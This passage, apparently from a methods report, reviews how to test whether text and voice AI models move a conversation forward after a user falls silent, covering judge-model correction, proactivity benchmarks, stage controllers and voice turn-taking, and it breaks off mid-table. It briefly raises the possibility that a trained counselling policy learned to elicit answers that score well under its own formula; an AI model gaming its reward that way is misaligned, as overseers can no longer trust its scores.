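Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it recognises 90% of real advances, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly rejects 95% of other replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. If *p* is the share that the judge labels as advances, the estimated true share is

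$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If B's 70% came from this judge, the corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 76%. B's false advances fall from 10% to about 6%. The judge missed some of B's good advances and wrongly labelled a few harmless replies as advances.

A's rates become 100% and 65%. A still becomes preferable when failing to move on is 2.5 times as bad as moving on when it should wait, because the correction scales both differences between the models by the same factor. But *d′* is now almost useless for comparing the two, because tiny changes in a rate near 0% or 100% change it a lot. With the usual fix for a rate of 100%, *d′* rises to 2.21 for A and 2.24 for B, although A still moves on in nearly two-thirds of the cases where it should wait. The difference between each model's two rates is steadier, at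 35 points for A and 71 for B.

The correction also makes the estimates less precise. Dividing by 0.85 widens B's margin from 11 points to 13. If the tester estimated the judge's accuracy from 100 hand-coded advances and 100 other replies, Lee and colleagues' formula widens the margin further, to about 14.

Very small samples can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one set of films from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Hand-coding a random sample of replies could cause the same problem here if a model almost always advanced the dialogue, because the sample would contain very few replies that didn't. The tester should make sure the sample includes enough of both kinds.

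Correcting one model's rate with the judge's accuracy on another model's replies is also risky. Suppose A's advances always include the sentence "Let's compare them", while B's first comparison question appears within a longer message. The judge might detect 90% of A's advances but only 75% of B's. B's corrected rate would then be 93%, not 76%.

Fiedler found a real case in which this kind of error reversed a result. On biology exam questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same accuracy figures widened the gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A different method, which used separate hand-labelled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14 to 15 points. With a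 judge that weak, no formula gives a trustworthy answer, and the tester should improve the judge or label the replies by hand.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

Fiedler's checklist for studies that use judge models asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, separate checks for each tested model, and a statement of which sources of chance the margins of error cover. A silence test has more parts, and a report of one should include:

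- the exact list of messages sent to each model, including the system prompt and every form of silent turn
- each model's full version name, the dates and settings of the runs, and the number of runs
- the written histories, or the simulated user's prompt and the rules that certify a finished stage
- the raters' estimates of whether the user was ready, and the penalties, with confirmation that the tester fixed both before reading any replies
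- the codes with examples, the rule for mixed replies, and the coders' agreement on each code before discussion
- the judge's prompt, version and settings, how often it repeats its own labels, and its accuracy on each model's replies
- the number of replies under each code, split by kind of silence and by first, second or third silence in a row, with margins of error calculated by session
- the replies themselves.

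Hallmen and André come close to this standard for their judges. They print the German prompts, state the random seeds and sampling settings, and report that most judges repeated 80% to 98% of their scores when run again. One model repeated only 44% to 56%, so they averaged its scores over three runs.

The replies are the most important data to save. Companies withdraw models, sometimes within months, and after that nobody can rerun the test on them. But another team can still rescore the saved replies, using a better judge or a different definition of moving the dialogue forward.

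## What text models do without direction, and what changes it

Published tests of initiative usually tell the model to take the lead or have the user keep writing, so they don't quite match Dana's blank turn. They still show which parts of leading a conversation are hard for models, and how much instructions, outside controllers and training can change their behavior.

### Choosing a goal and guiding someone to it

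*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides proactive conversation into two tasks and tests 22 models on both. In target planning, the model reads about a user and something that has just happened, then writes a goal for the conversation and the steps towards it. For Dana, it might read that she has missed three classes and has an exam in two weeks, and set a goal of helping her find another way to attend. In dialogue guidance, the model already has a goal and steps. It starts the conversation and has up to six turns to bring a simulated user to the goal. Some simulated users are agreeable and others resist.

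GPT-4o wrote the 328 scenarios, simulated the users and scored the results from 1 to 10. It scored each plan by comparing it with a reference plan, and scored guidance by whether the model went step by step, used the information it had about the user, had an appropriate tone, kept its messages short and sounded natural.

Planning scores ranged from 4.93 to 7.60, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring highest, and guidance scores ranged from 6.82 to 9.01, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest. Six models ran both with reasoning, writing out their thoughts before replying, and without it, answering directly.

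| Model | Planning, direct | Planning, reasoning | Guidance, direct | Guidance, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.40 | 9.01 | 8.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.25 | 6.52 | 8.34 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6.43 | 6.81 | 8.55 | 8.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 | 6.98 | 8.61 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.91 | 6.70 | 8.61 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 | 6.51 | 8.50 | 8.38 |

Reasoning helped with planning, though hardly at all for Claude, and slightly lowered guidance scores for five of the six models. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen and DeepSeek models put more steps into their opening message when they reasoned first. In Dana's session, that would be like asking her to compare the options, pick one and set a date in one message. Some reasoning models also left their notes in their messages, with labels such as "sub-target 1". Guidance scores fell by at most 0.19 points,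 and reasoning helped some models with the most resistant users, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a model bad at leading.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues had models guide the user without being given a goal, in 180 conversations per model. Qwen2.5-7B's guidance score fell from 8.15 to 6.05 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 8.92 to 7.98. Part of the drop may be unfair, since a model could lose points for leading the user toward a different goal that was also sensible. Even so, the drop suggests that a good guidance score depends partly on someone else having chosen the goal.

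All these models are several generations old. The more lasting limitation is that the task required them to lead and the simulated user always answered, so a model could score 9 for guidance here and still wait indefinitely for the user in an ordinary chat.

Many later tests have been about agents. Harfi and colleagues list ProAgentBench and PARE, which score how an agent steps in while someone works on a computer, and PROBE, in which an agent searches stored information for bottlenecks. Their own benchmark, ProactBench, is more useful here because it tests models in conversation without instructing them to be proactive.

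### When the user says the task is done

ProactBench, from May 2026, has 198 conversations with 624 scored turns, which its designers call trigger points. They come in three types:

- Emergent (201 turns): one detail early in the conversation implies a need. A designer preparing a review package mentions that the coordinator is away this week, and a good reply points out the risk to the schedule.
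- Critical (232 turns): the model has to combine several details. Someone leaving for two nights mentions ripe tomatoes, and a good reply notes that the tomatoes won't last until they get back.
- Recovery (191 turns): the user signals that the task is complete, and the model should add something useful that draws on an earlier detail. The advice about packing the hatchback is an example.

A planning model, GPT-5.4, wrote the criteria for a pass, a partial pass and a fail before anyone saw the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the assistant's side of the original conversations. Each of the 16 tested models then rewrote only the scored replies, so they all faced the same histories. The table gives the pass rates for eight of these models.

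| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

Recovery had the lowest pass rate of the three types for 15 of the 16 models. Harfi and colleagues sorted 1,079 failed replies from eight models and found that 44% were pleasant but empty sign-offs and 45% repeated the finished work. Qwen3.5-397B mostly signed off, while GPT-5.5 mostly repeated the finished work.

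GPT-5.5 leads the other models, but probably by less than GPT-5.4's scoring indicates. With partial passes counted as half, its lead over the next model was 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, 8.2 when Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same replies, and 5.0 when Kimi K2.6 did. GPT-5.4 may favour replies that resemble its own.

### Why other benchmarks predict Recovery poorly

Harfi and colleagues compared these scores with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, science, maths, coding, software repair and instruction-following. A model that does well on one of the six usually does well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.83. Emergent and Critical scores correlate with the six benchmarks about as strongly, averaging 0.80 and 0.86. Recovery averages only 0.51, and none of its six correlations is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

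Kimi K2.6 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench (89.6 to 85.0) and nearly matches it on software repair, but GPT-5.5 passes five times as many Recovery turns.

Some of the weakness may be statistical. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of Recovery turns, and small differences affect a ranking more when scores are this close. With only 16 models, the average correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71.

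Harfi and colleagues think the main reason is habit. In a Recovery turn, the user asks for nothing, so the score depends on whether the model tends to add anything. Memory doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because the pass rate didn't fall for 15 of the 16 models when the relevant detail came earlier in the conversation.

They tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria for each Recovery turn and having it reply again. Excluding ties, people preferred the new reply to the original in 80% of 144 comparisons, so the model was evidently already able to write better replies.

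That result supports the explanation based on habit, but it is weaker evidence that users want the additions. Raters had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", which gave them a reason to pick the more proactive one even if they found the additions unnecessary. The criteria also indicated that something was worth adding, so the model didn't have to notice this without help, which is a large part of the skill.

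### A finished task is not a silence

By the time Dana says "That's everything, thanks", the five stages are complete and the best reply is probably a short goodbye. But on a Recovery turn, a reply that only says goodbye fails. To pass, the model would have to add something like "Ask the college about last Tuesday's recording too, since you missed that class."

That would be a good addition. But a silence after three options is a different problem, because Dana hasn't said whether she is finished and there is still work left in the session. The model has to estimate whether she is ready, then choose whether to wait, ask or open the comparison. The next stage is already known, so the model doesn't need to generate a new idea.

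A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that always signs off politely after the user wraps up would fail Recovery turns but might still advance reliably between stages. A model with a high Recovery score might keep the conversation going when Dana wants to leave.

ProactBench can't detect that second problem, because every scored Recovery turn is an opportunity to add something, and a model gets no credit for recognising that the user has had enough. Harfi and colleagues accept that the aim should be to learn "when initiative is welcome", and suggest combining their benchmark with preferences from real users.

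### A score belongs to a model and its instructions

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 10.5% of Recovery turns with no special instructions, but it wrote replies that people preferred when it was given the criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about a point lower in ProactiveEval when it had to guide a conversation without a stated goal. Because the models themselves did not change, each score describes a model with a particular set of instructions.

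For Dana's session, this makes "Does this model lead?" too vague to answer. A tester can report how often the model advances the dialogue with its default instructions, with the company's real prompt, or with the five stages listed. If the company's prompt says "Never rush the client", a low score could mean that the model is following that instruction.

Instructions can also raise the number of advances without improving the model's judgement. Suppose a tester runs 50 silences after finished stages and 50 during unfinished ones, with a penalty of 1 for each missed advance and 3 for each false one. These results are invented:

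| Instructions | Advances when due | False advances | Total penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| "Keep the session moving" | 40 | 21 | 73 |
| A description of when each stage is finished | 40 | 5 | 25 |

Both changes double the number of good advances. But the first makes the session worse overall, because the model becomes quicker to move on after both kinds of silence (*d′* stays at about 1.0). The second raises *d′* to 2.1, so the model is better at telling the two kinds of silence apart.

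### Eleven stages and an outside controller

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of prompts and controllers. It divided a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy into eleven stages. The stages run from greeting, setting an agenda and checking the client's mood, through identifying problems and learning how thoughts affect feelings, to a summary, homework and feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played both the counsellor and clients with anxiety or depression.

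A separate program, the controller, decides when a stage is finished. After each client reply, it calculates

$$G = \frac{S + E}{2}$$

*S* measures how similar the reply is in meaning to a written description of the stage's goal, rescaled so that a raw similarity of 0.3 or less becomes 0 and 0.7 or more becomes 1. *E* is another model's estimate of the probability that the reply implies the goal has been met. The stage ends when *G* reaches 0.8. For example, a raw similarity of 0.6 becomes an *S* of 0.75, so the reply needs an *E* of at least 0.85 to end the stage.

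If no reply reaches 0.8, the controller moves on after 2 turns in the greeting, 10 in each of the five central stages and 3 in each of the others.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of running the session. A plain prompt only instructed the model to be a supportive counsellor. A full-protocol prompt listed all eleven stages and let the model decide when to move on. A third version used the controller and showed the model only the current stage. Two other versions also gave the model a strategy for each reply, such as "support" or "clarify", chosen either at random or by a trained policy. The success score is the average of *G* at the end of each stage.

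| Version | Who decides when to move on | Success, anxiety | Success, depression | Counsellor messages, anxiety | Counsellor messages, depression |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-protocol prompt | The model | 0.479 | 0.383 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Current stage only | The controller | 0.782 | 0.765 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Plus random strategies | The controller | 0.766 | 0.773 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Plus learned strategies (DeepSAGE) | The controller | 0.849 | 0.840 | 46.1 | 47.6 |

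The plain prompt has no success score because it doesn't follow the stages, so this comparison can't show how far it would have got through the session. Its results on other measures were mixed. Depressed clients wrote shorter replies with the plain prompt than with DeepSAGE, but their distress, as scored by a model that rates emotion, dropped the most with the plain prompt.

The full-protocol result is the most informative for a silence test. Those sessions could last at most 50 counsellor messages, and they averaged exactly 50.0 in both groups, so every one ran to the limit, even though the prompt listed all the stages and told the model to finish after the last one. Listing the stages in the prompt evidently isn't enough to make a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini move through them.

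The controller's higher success scores call for more caution, because the same formula is used both to advance the session and to score it. A controller that holds each stage until *G* reaches 0.8 will produce high values of *G*. The simulated client's prompt also named the current stage, which could help the client give the kind of answer the formula scores highly. The full-protocol model had a much longer prompt to follow, so some of the gap may come from prompt length rather than from what decided when to move on.

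### Moving on because time is up

Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold for counting a stage as finished and measured how many transitions were forced, with the controller moving on at the turn limit before the goal was met. No transitions were forced at a threshold of 0.6, but 39% were at 0.8 and 67% at 0.9. Because the turn limits stayed the same, a stricter threshold made the controller leave more stages unfinished.

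The version that showed the model only the current stage probably had even more forced transitions. The turn limits add up to 67. If they count counsellor messages, as the session lengths suggest, this version's averages of 64.5 and 66.0 mean that it ran nearly every stage to the limit. Its higher success score can't be evidence of good timing if the turn limits usually forced the transitions.

The controller would handle Dana's silence badly. A blank reply can't show that she has met a goal, so *G* stays low and the controller keeps the stage open. This is a missed advance if she is waiting for the model to go on, but it becomes a false advance if she is still thinking when the limit arrives. The formula also scores only her latest reply. If Dana had named her options over three messages and finished with "That's all", the last message might score too low to close the stage.

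Sessions need some limit, or a client who never satisfies the formula would stay in one stage forever. But reaching the limit shows only that the stage has taken a long time, so that would be a good time to check in.

### Other ways to decide when to move on

SuDoSys, a 2024 counselling chatbot that followed the World Health Organization's Problem Management Plus guidelines, already combined a language model with a stage controller and a record of what the client had said. With that record, a controller can judge a stage by everything the client has said in it.

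A more recent chatbot uses a second call to the same language model to check progress. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) introduces this chatbot, overit, which leads people through one session of about 20 minutes after a breakup. The session has four phases: tell the story, find a painful belief, consider other explanations, and sum up. On each turn, one call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply, with instructions only for the current phase. A parallel call reads the last three exchanges and checks whether the person has met five milestones, including naming a limiting belief, considering another interpretation and reaching a new insight.

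Menzel and colleagues separated the two jobs because models follow long lists of instructions less reliably, and because a model that has to both comfort and challenge someone tends just to comfort them. The same division would suit Dana's session, where one model call could write the reply and another could check whether she had discussed every option.

The program moves between phases mainly by counting turns, up to 18 for the session. Only the first milestone can delay it, because the program can't leave the second phase until someone has named a limiting belief. It can still move to the summing-up before the person has seriously considered another explanation.

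In a trial with 254 adults, distress on a 16-question scale fell by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group after a week. About a third of participants missed that follow-up. The trial is evidence that the session helped, but the control group had no chatbot, so the result doesn't show that the phases or the milestone checks were the reason.

Simpler methods detect the stall itself. A rule that moves the session on after two empty turns in a row would be easy to build and test. Or a timer could offer Dana a choice after a set wait, such as "More time" or "Compare the options". The timer leaves the decision with her and doesn't depend on a model inferring what she wants, but it does require her to answer.

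| Method | What happens if Dana is thinking | What happens if Dana is waiting for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides from a list of stages | Depends on the model | It may stay in the stage |
| Goal score with a turn limit | It moves on at the limit | It moves on at the limit |
| Turn count with a milestone | It moves on when the count is reached, unless the milestone is missing | It waits for the count, and longer if the milestone is missing |
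| Two empty turns in a row | It interrupts her after the second | It moves on after the second |
| Timer with a choice | She can ask for more time | She can choose to go on |

None of the automatic rules in the table can separate the two cases from silence alone, so a controller that relies on them only changes how long the session waits. To tell the cases apart, a controller has to use what Dana said earlier, such as "I can't think of any more" or "There's one more, let me think". It could then make better decisions than the model does alone.

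### What training changes

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train DeepSAGE's policy, which chooses a strategy for each reply. They rewarded the policy when the counsellor's reply fitted the conversation and the stage's goal, and when clients talked about themselves. Each extra turn in a stage brought a small penalty. Compared with choosing strategies at random, the trained policy raised the success score by about 0.08 for anxious clients and 0.07 for depressed ones, and shortened sessions by four or five counsellor messages.

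The policy got better at asking for the right things. It never decides when to advance, so the sessions got shorter mainly because clients sooner gave replies that met the controller's criteria. That could be good counselling, or the policy may have learned which questions lead to answers that score well under the formula. Six experts who reviewed 18 of the conversations found most of them realistic, but noted that the counsellor sometimes moved towards solutions before properly reflecting the client's feelings.

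The policy also had no way to leave the protocol. When Zhang and colleagues gave it messages about self-harm or abuse, it always selected the strategy of exploring the user's unhelpful thoughts, because none of its seven strategies was to get human help. A controller for vulnerable users needs a way to stop the protocol.

Chen and colleagues trained the model that writes the replies. They turned the *PsychePass* tournament verdicts into 9,193 examples for training a reward model, which scores a reply on a given ability. Then they had Qwen3-8B write eight replies to each of about 2,000 prompts and trained it to favour the ones with higher rewards. To check that it hadn't just memorised the clients, they compared the original and trained versions on 100 new ones.

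The trained version won 59.5% of the comparisons, lost 26.0% and tied the rest. (The paper's introduction gives 62% and 25%.) It improved on nine of the twelve abilities, including Progression, and got worse on Crisis, Suggestion and Ethics. The largest gains included Empathy, where its share of wins was 82%, against 31% for the original, and Diversity, at 92% against 4%.

Progression rose because the judge preferred the trained model's handling of it more often, which doesn't show that the model moved the dialogue forward more often or at better moments. The reward model was also trained on a judge model's verdicts, so some of the gain may come from matching that judge's preferences.

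The fall in Suggestion is also a reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues explain that general models tend to give direct advice and that training for counselling may reduce this. That would be an improvement for many clients, but Dana needs the model to propose what to do, which Chu-Carroll and Brown call task initiative, at least some of the time when she has to choose a step. A model could become better at changing the subject but less likely to help her decide.

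When Dong and colleagues retrained models, they changed how readily the models acted but not their judgement, and the same could have happened with Progression. A tester could check by running the original and trained versions on Dana's matched pairs. If training had only made the model more likely to advance, the trained version would also open the comparison more often than the original after "There's one more, let me think."

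## Silence measured in seconds in voice assistants

In a text test, the tester decides when the model receives a silent turn. A voice system has to determine when a pause is long enough to count as one. When Dana says "I could swap the shift, or ask for recordings" and stops, the system must determine whether she has finished her turn before the model can sensibly take the lead.

When a voice system misjudges the end of a user's turn, the model can appear to lead the conversation badly. If the system treats a one-second breath as the end of Dana's turn, the model may start the comparison while she is still naming options. The transcript will show a false advance, even if the model responded sensibly to the words it had received.

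### How a voice system decides that a turn is over

Most voice assistants have relied on voice activity detection (VAD), software that marks incoming audio as speech or silence. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) explains that the system treats a long enough silence as the end of the user's turn and has the model reply. In the Realtime API, OpenAI's service for building voice applications, the default wait is half a second. A shorter wait makes replies faster but also makes the assistant more likely to interrupt a user who has only paused.

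Simple voice activity detection (VAD) doesn't take into account what the user said, so "I can't think of any more" and "There's one more, let me think" both get a reply after the same half-second of silence. Rudaz and colleagues cite research on voice assistants for people with dementia, in which short pauses in the middle of a sentence often triggered replies that frustrated the speaker.

OpenAI also offers semantic VAD, in which another model estimates whether the user has finished speaking. If Dana trails off with "uhhm" while trying to think of a fourth option, the system waits longer, up to 2, 4 or 8 seconds depending on the setting.

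*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, defines full-duplex dialogue as a system's ability to receive the user's audio while it speaks and decide whether to continue, stop, give a brief acknowledgement or resume. Unlike most text models, a full-duplex model can also respond to a silence by saying nothing.

### From "noinput" to the idle timeout

VAD can detect the end of Dana's speech only if she has spoken. If she says nothing after the model's last message, something else has to prompt the model.

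Automated phone menus have long used a timer to detect silence. In VoiceXML, a standard language for programming them, a "noinput" event occurs when the caller says nothing within a time set by the developer. The developer also decides in advance what happens next, usually a repeat of the question, and can write a different response for a second or third silence.

OpenAI's idle timeout keeps the timer but leaves the words to the model. Bakkum (2025), in *Developer notes on the Realtime API*, describes how it works. With the six-second setting from the sample code, the sequence is:

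1. The model finishes its reply, and the audio finishes playing.
2. Six seconds pass without VAD detecting any speech.
3. The server sends an event called `input_audio_buffer.timeout_triggered`.
4. The server adds the empty stretch of audio to the conversation history.
5. The model replies, perhaps with "Are you still there?"

The fourth step creates a spoken version of the silent turn. Bakkum explains that including the audio lets the model check whether VAD missed something the user said. A recording of a quiet room therefore makes a more realistic test than perfect digital silence.

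Developers can set the timeout anywhere from 5 to 30 seconds, but it works only with the simpler VAD. The more complex VAD is better at judging when Dana has finished speaking, but developers who use it have to build their own timer if they want the assistant to respond when she never starts.

OpenAI says the timeout makes the model "prompt the user to continue the conversation based on the current context". Such a prompt suits a phone call on a bad line. In Dana's session, "Are you still there?" would fail to move the conversation forward if she had finished her list and was waiting for the comparison. The developer could instruct the model to start the comparison in that case, and a silence test would show whether it did.

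The timer counts from the model's latest reply, so it probably restarts after each one. If every reply lasted three seconds, a six-second timeout would make the model speak 6, 15 and 24 seconds into the user's 30-second silence, and the check-ins would quickly become nagging.

In an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Bot continues conversation even when the user does not say anything*, a model responded to the developer's greeting by asking how they were, then spoke four more times without getting an answer. One of those turns began "Sure, let's dive into it", as if the developer had suggested something. In the next, the model said it had heard Chinese and switched to that language. Background noise might have triggered these turns, and a single transcript can't show how often this happens.

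### Short pauses in real conversations

In *People Making Conversation* (October 2026), Bastani and Modarressi tested voice systems on pauses from real conversations. From 176 lively, unscripted conversations, they picked 427 pauses, after which the same person kept speaking, and 482 turn ends, after which the other person replied. They gave each system the conversation up to each of these points, then played the next stretch of audio in real time.

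The correct response was whatever the human listener had done, which at a pause was always to stay silent. The table shows results for 300 randomly chosen pauses, except for semantic VAD, whose results cover 173 of those pauses.

| System | Type | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the person resumed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moshi | Full-duplex | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| PersonaPlex | Full-duplex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
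| GPT Realtime, 300 ms wait | Hosted | 1% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT Realtime, 500 ms wait | Hosted | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT Realtime, semantic VAD | Hosted | 5% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Hosted | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Grok Voice | Hosted | 0% | 7% | 86% |

The hosted systems, which run on the companies' servers, almost always replied. Grok Voice rarely spoke during a pause, but this was because it was slow. Its first words came a median of 3.9 seconds after the pause began, while the median pause lasted just under one second.

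Lengthening GPT Realtime's wait from 300 to 500 milliseconds cut its interruption rate from 26% to 17%, with no change to the model. The rate therefore depends on both the model and its turn-detection settings. Bastani and Modarressi acknowledge this and note that their settings requested a reply from the hosted models as soon as speech ended. OpenAI plans a January 2027 shutdown of the GPT Realtime version they tested, so the effect of the settings is now more useful than the scores.

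The full-duplex models stayed silent more often, but they also interrupted more. Moshi was silent at 39% of pauses and at 19% of turn ends, where the listener had replied, so it distinguished the two better than chance. Some of its silence at pauses probably came from a general tendency not to answer. The hosted systems' results at turn ends don't measure whether they recognised the end of a turn, because the test program signalled it to them.

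### When silence looks like patience

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It tested 14 voice models on 400 pauses of 0.2 to 1 second inside a user's turn, half between sentences and half within them. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stayed silent through all 400. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live stayed silent through 98% of the pauses between sentences and all of those within them.

These results are less impressive than they look, because a system that waits half a second before preparing a reply can hardly start speaking before a one-second pause ends. It would score well even if it was about to interrupt. Bastani and Modarressi included only pauses of at least 0.6 seconds, and about a tenth of these lasted more than 2.26 seconds, so slow systems had more time to interrupt.

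*DuplexAct* also checks whether a model that stayed silent during a pause later used what the person said after it. After pauses between sentences, GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 91.5% of cases. FLM-Audio stayed silent through 94.5% of these pauses but used what the person said next in only 14.8% of those cases. When Dana pauses and then names a fourth option, staying silent is useful only if the model then adds that option to the list.

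A camera could help a system recognise that Dana is thinking, since people often look away while they think. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clips from real video calls. Thirteen clips showed a brief pause within someone's turn, and 18 showed a pause in which the person also looked away. The system was supposed to stay silent in both cases, and a judge model scored the system from 0 to 5.

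| System | Brief pause, with video | Brief pause, audio only | Looking away, with video | Looking away, audio only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 3.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native | 3.46 | 3.85 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 2.73 | 3.08 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| GPT Realtime | 2.31 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 2.41 |

Video helped only GPT Realtime. For the other models, it made no difference or lowered the score, even when the speaker visibly looked away. The margins of error are wide because there were so few clips. Human listeners scored 5.00 on the brief pauses but 3.71 when the speaker looked away, so the judge's criteria for a good response didn't always match what people did.

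### Silences that go on

Pauses of a second or two are too short to show what a voice model does when the user stays quiet. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 seconds of silence after a model had answered a question. BayLing-Duplex resumed talking in every trial and produced about 69 seconds of speech, while Lychee-FD resumed talking in only 2.5% of trials.

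Hu and colleagues then used a standard reinforcement learning method to train the models to stop for a real interruption but keep talking through an "uh-huh". The reward depended only on whether a model stopped within two seconds. After this training, Lychee-FD also began talking again in every long silence, producing about 46 seconds of speech. The method applied the reward to all the model's timing decisions, including when to start speaking. An alternative that calculated the reward from the model's stopping probabilities reduced the rate of talking again in long silences to zero for both models.

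A developer who trains a voice model to handle interruptions should therefore repeat the silence tests afterwards. Starting again after a complete answer is usually unnecessary, so it makes sense to treat it as a fault in this test. But zero isn't always the right target. If Dana had finished her list and was waiting for the comparison, 100 seconds of silence from the model would be a serious missed advance.

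A long silence from the model can also be a malfunction. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) counted silences of at least two minutes while models listened to 40 recorded conversations. The models nearly always spoke again, but the silence seemed to be a step towards gibberish. Before giving a model credit for waiting, the tester should check whether it makes sense when it resumes speaking.

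### Speaking up without a request

*From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, April 2026) introduces ProVoice-Bench, which tests whether a voice model offers help at the right times. The benchmark has 1,182 samples. The model should speak up in some and stay quiet in others. The examples below adapt the benchmark's four tasks to Dana.

| Task | When the model should speak | Example |
|---|---|---|
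| Proactive Intent Capture | The conversation implies a need | Dana tells a friend she ought to email the college, and the model offers to draft the message |
| Latent Topic Monitor | Someone raises a topic the user asked it to listen for | Dana's manager mentions next week's shifts |
| Context Fact Checking | The user contradicts information on their phone | Dana says the class starts at seven, but her calendar says six |
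| Environment Sound Sensing | A sound the user specified occurs | Dana's alarm goes off |

Recall is the share of real opportunities in which the model spoke. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with no valid trigger in which it spoke. Three models ran both with and without reasoning before replying.

| Model | Recall, direct | False positives, direct | Recall, reasoning | False positives, reasoning |
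|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mimo-Audio | 49% | 26% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 69% | 38% | 74% | 17% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94% | 87% | 88% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models often speak when they shouldn't. The clearest case is Step-Audio-R1 without reasoning, which reached 94% recall mostly by speaking almost every time. Reasoning made it much better at distinguishing when to speak from when to stay silent, raising *d′* from about 0.5 to 1.7. But for sounds, reasoning raised the false-positive rate of all three models, for example from 11% to 53% for Mimo-Audio.

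All the models are open and have 7 to 33 billion parameters, so newer systems may do much better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how long the models took to reason, and a good suggestion can come too late in a spoken conversation. More importantly for Dana's session, the benchmark's audio contains a cue that it may be time to speak, such as a remark or an alarm. When Dana stops talking after listing her options, the model has to use the silence and what came before it to decide whether to speak.

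### What the timing tests leave out

Almost all the pauses in these tests are too short to show whether a model can lead a conversation. Bastani and Modarressi excluded turn ends where the reply came more than three seconds later, which removed long lapses when nobody was obliged to speak. *DuplexAct* tests pauses of up to one second. Hu and colleagues waited much longer, but they counted all new speech as a fault.

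The tests also give little evidence of whether the model chose the right next step. *DuplexAct* checks whether a reply used the user's later words, and ProVoice-Bench compares the model's actions and words with a reference answer. But neither has a sequence of stages, so a relevant reply that kept Dana listing options could score as well as one that started comparing them.

*DuplexAct-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark despite its name, has two useful categories. In Active Silence, the model must stay quiet for a set period. In Proactive Initiation, it must make its first meaningful contribution within a set period. A test of Dana's session could use both and also require that the contribution open the correct stage.

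### Dana's session with a clock

The length of a silence gives the model some evidence about whether Dana is ready. Suppose that, while she is thinking, she has an even chance of speaking in any five-second period, but when she is ready for the next stage, she waits for the model. If *p* is the chance that she was ready when the silence began, the chance after *t* seconds is

$$P(\text{ready after } t) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,2^{-t/5}}$$

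| Just before the silence | At the start | After 2 s | After 10 s | After 30 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The model asked for another option | 10% | 13% | 31% | 88% |
| It was unclear whether the list was finished | 50% | 57% | 80% | 98% |
| Dana said she had no more ideas | 95% | 96% | 99% | Over 99% |

With the penalties used earlier for an ordinary session, the model should wait below 30%, check in between 30% and 90%, and advance above 90%. In the unclear case, it would therefore check in after only two seconds. A voice model can reasonably wait a little longer, because a few more seconds would barely inconvenience Dana and may resolve the uncertainty.

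The five-second figure is invented, and it wouldn't suit every silence. Dana might need a minute to look up a timetable. She might have left the room after 30 seconds, a possibility the formula leaves out. So the table below uses judgement as well as the calculation. Each cell gives the right response if neither of them has spoken by then.

| Stage | Just before the silence | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
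|---|---|---|---|---|
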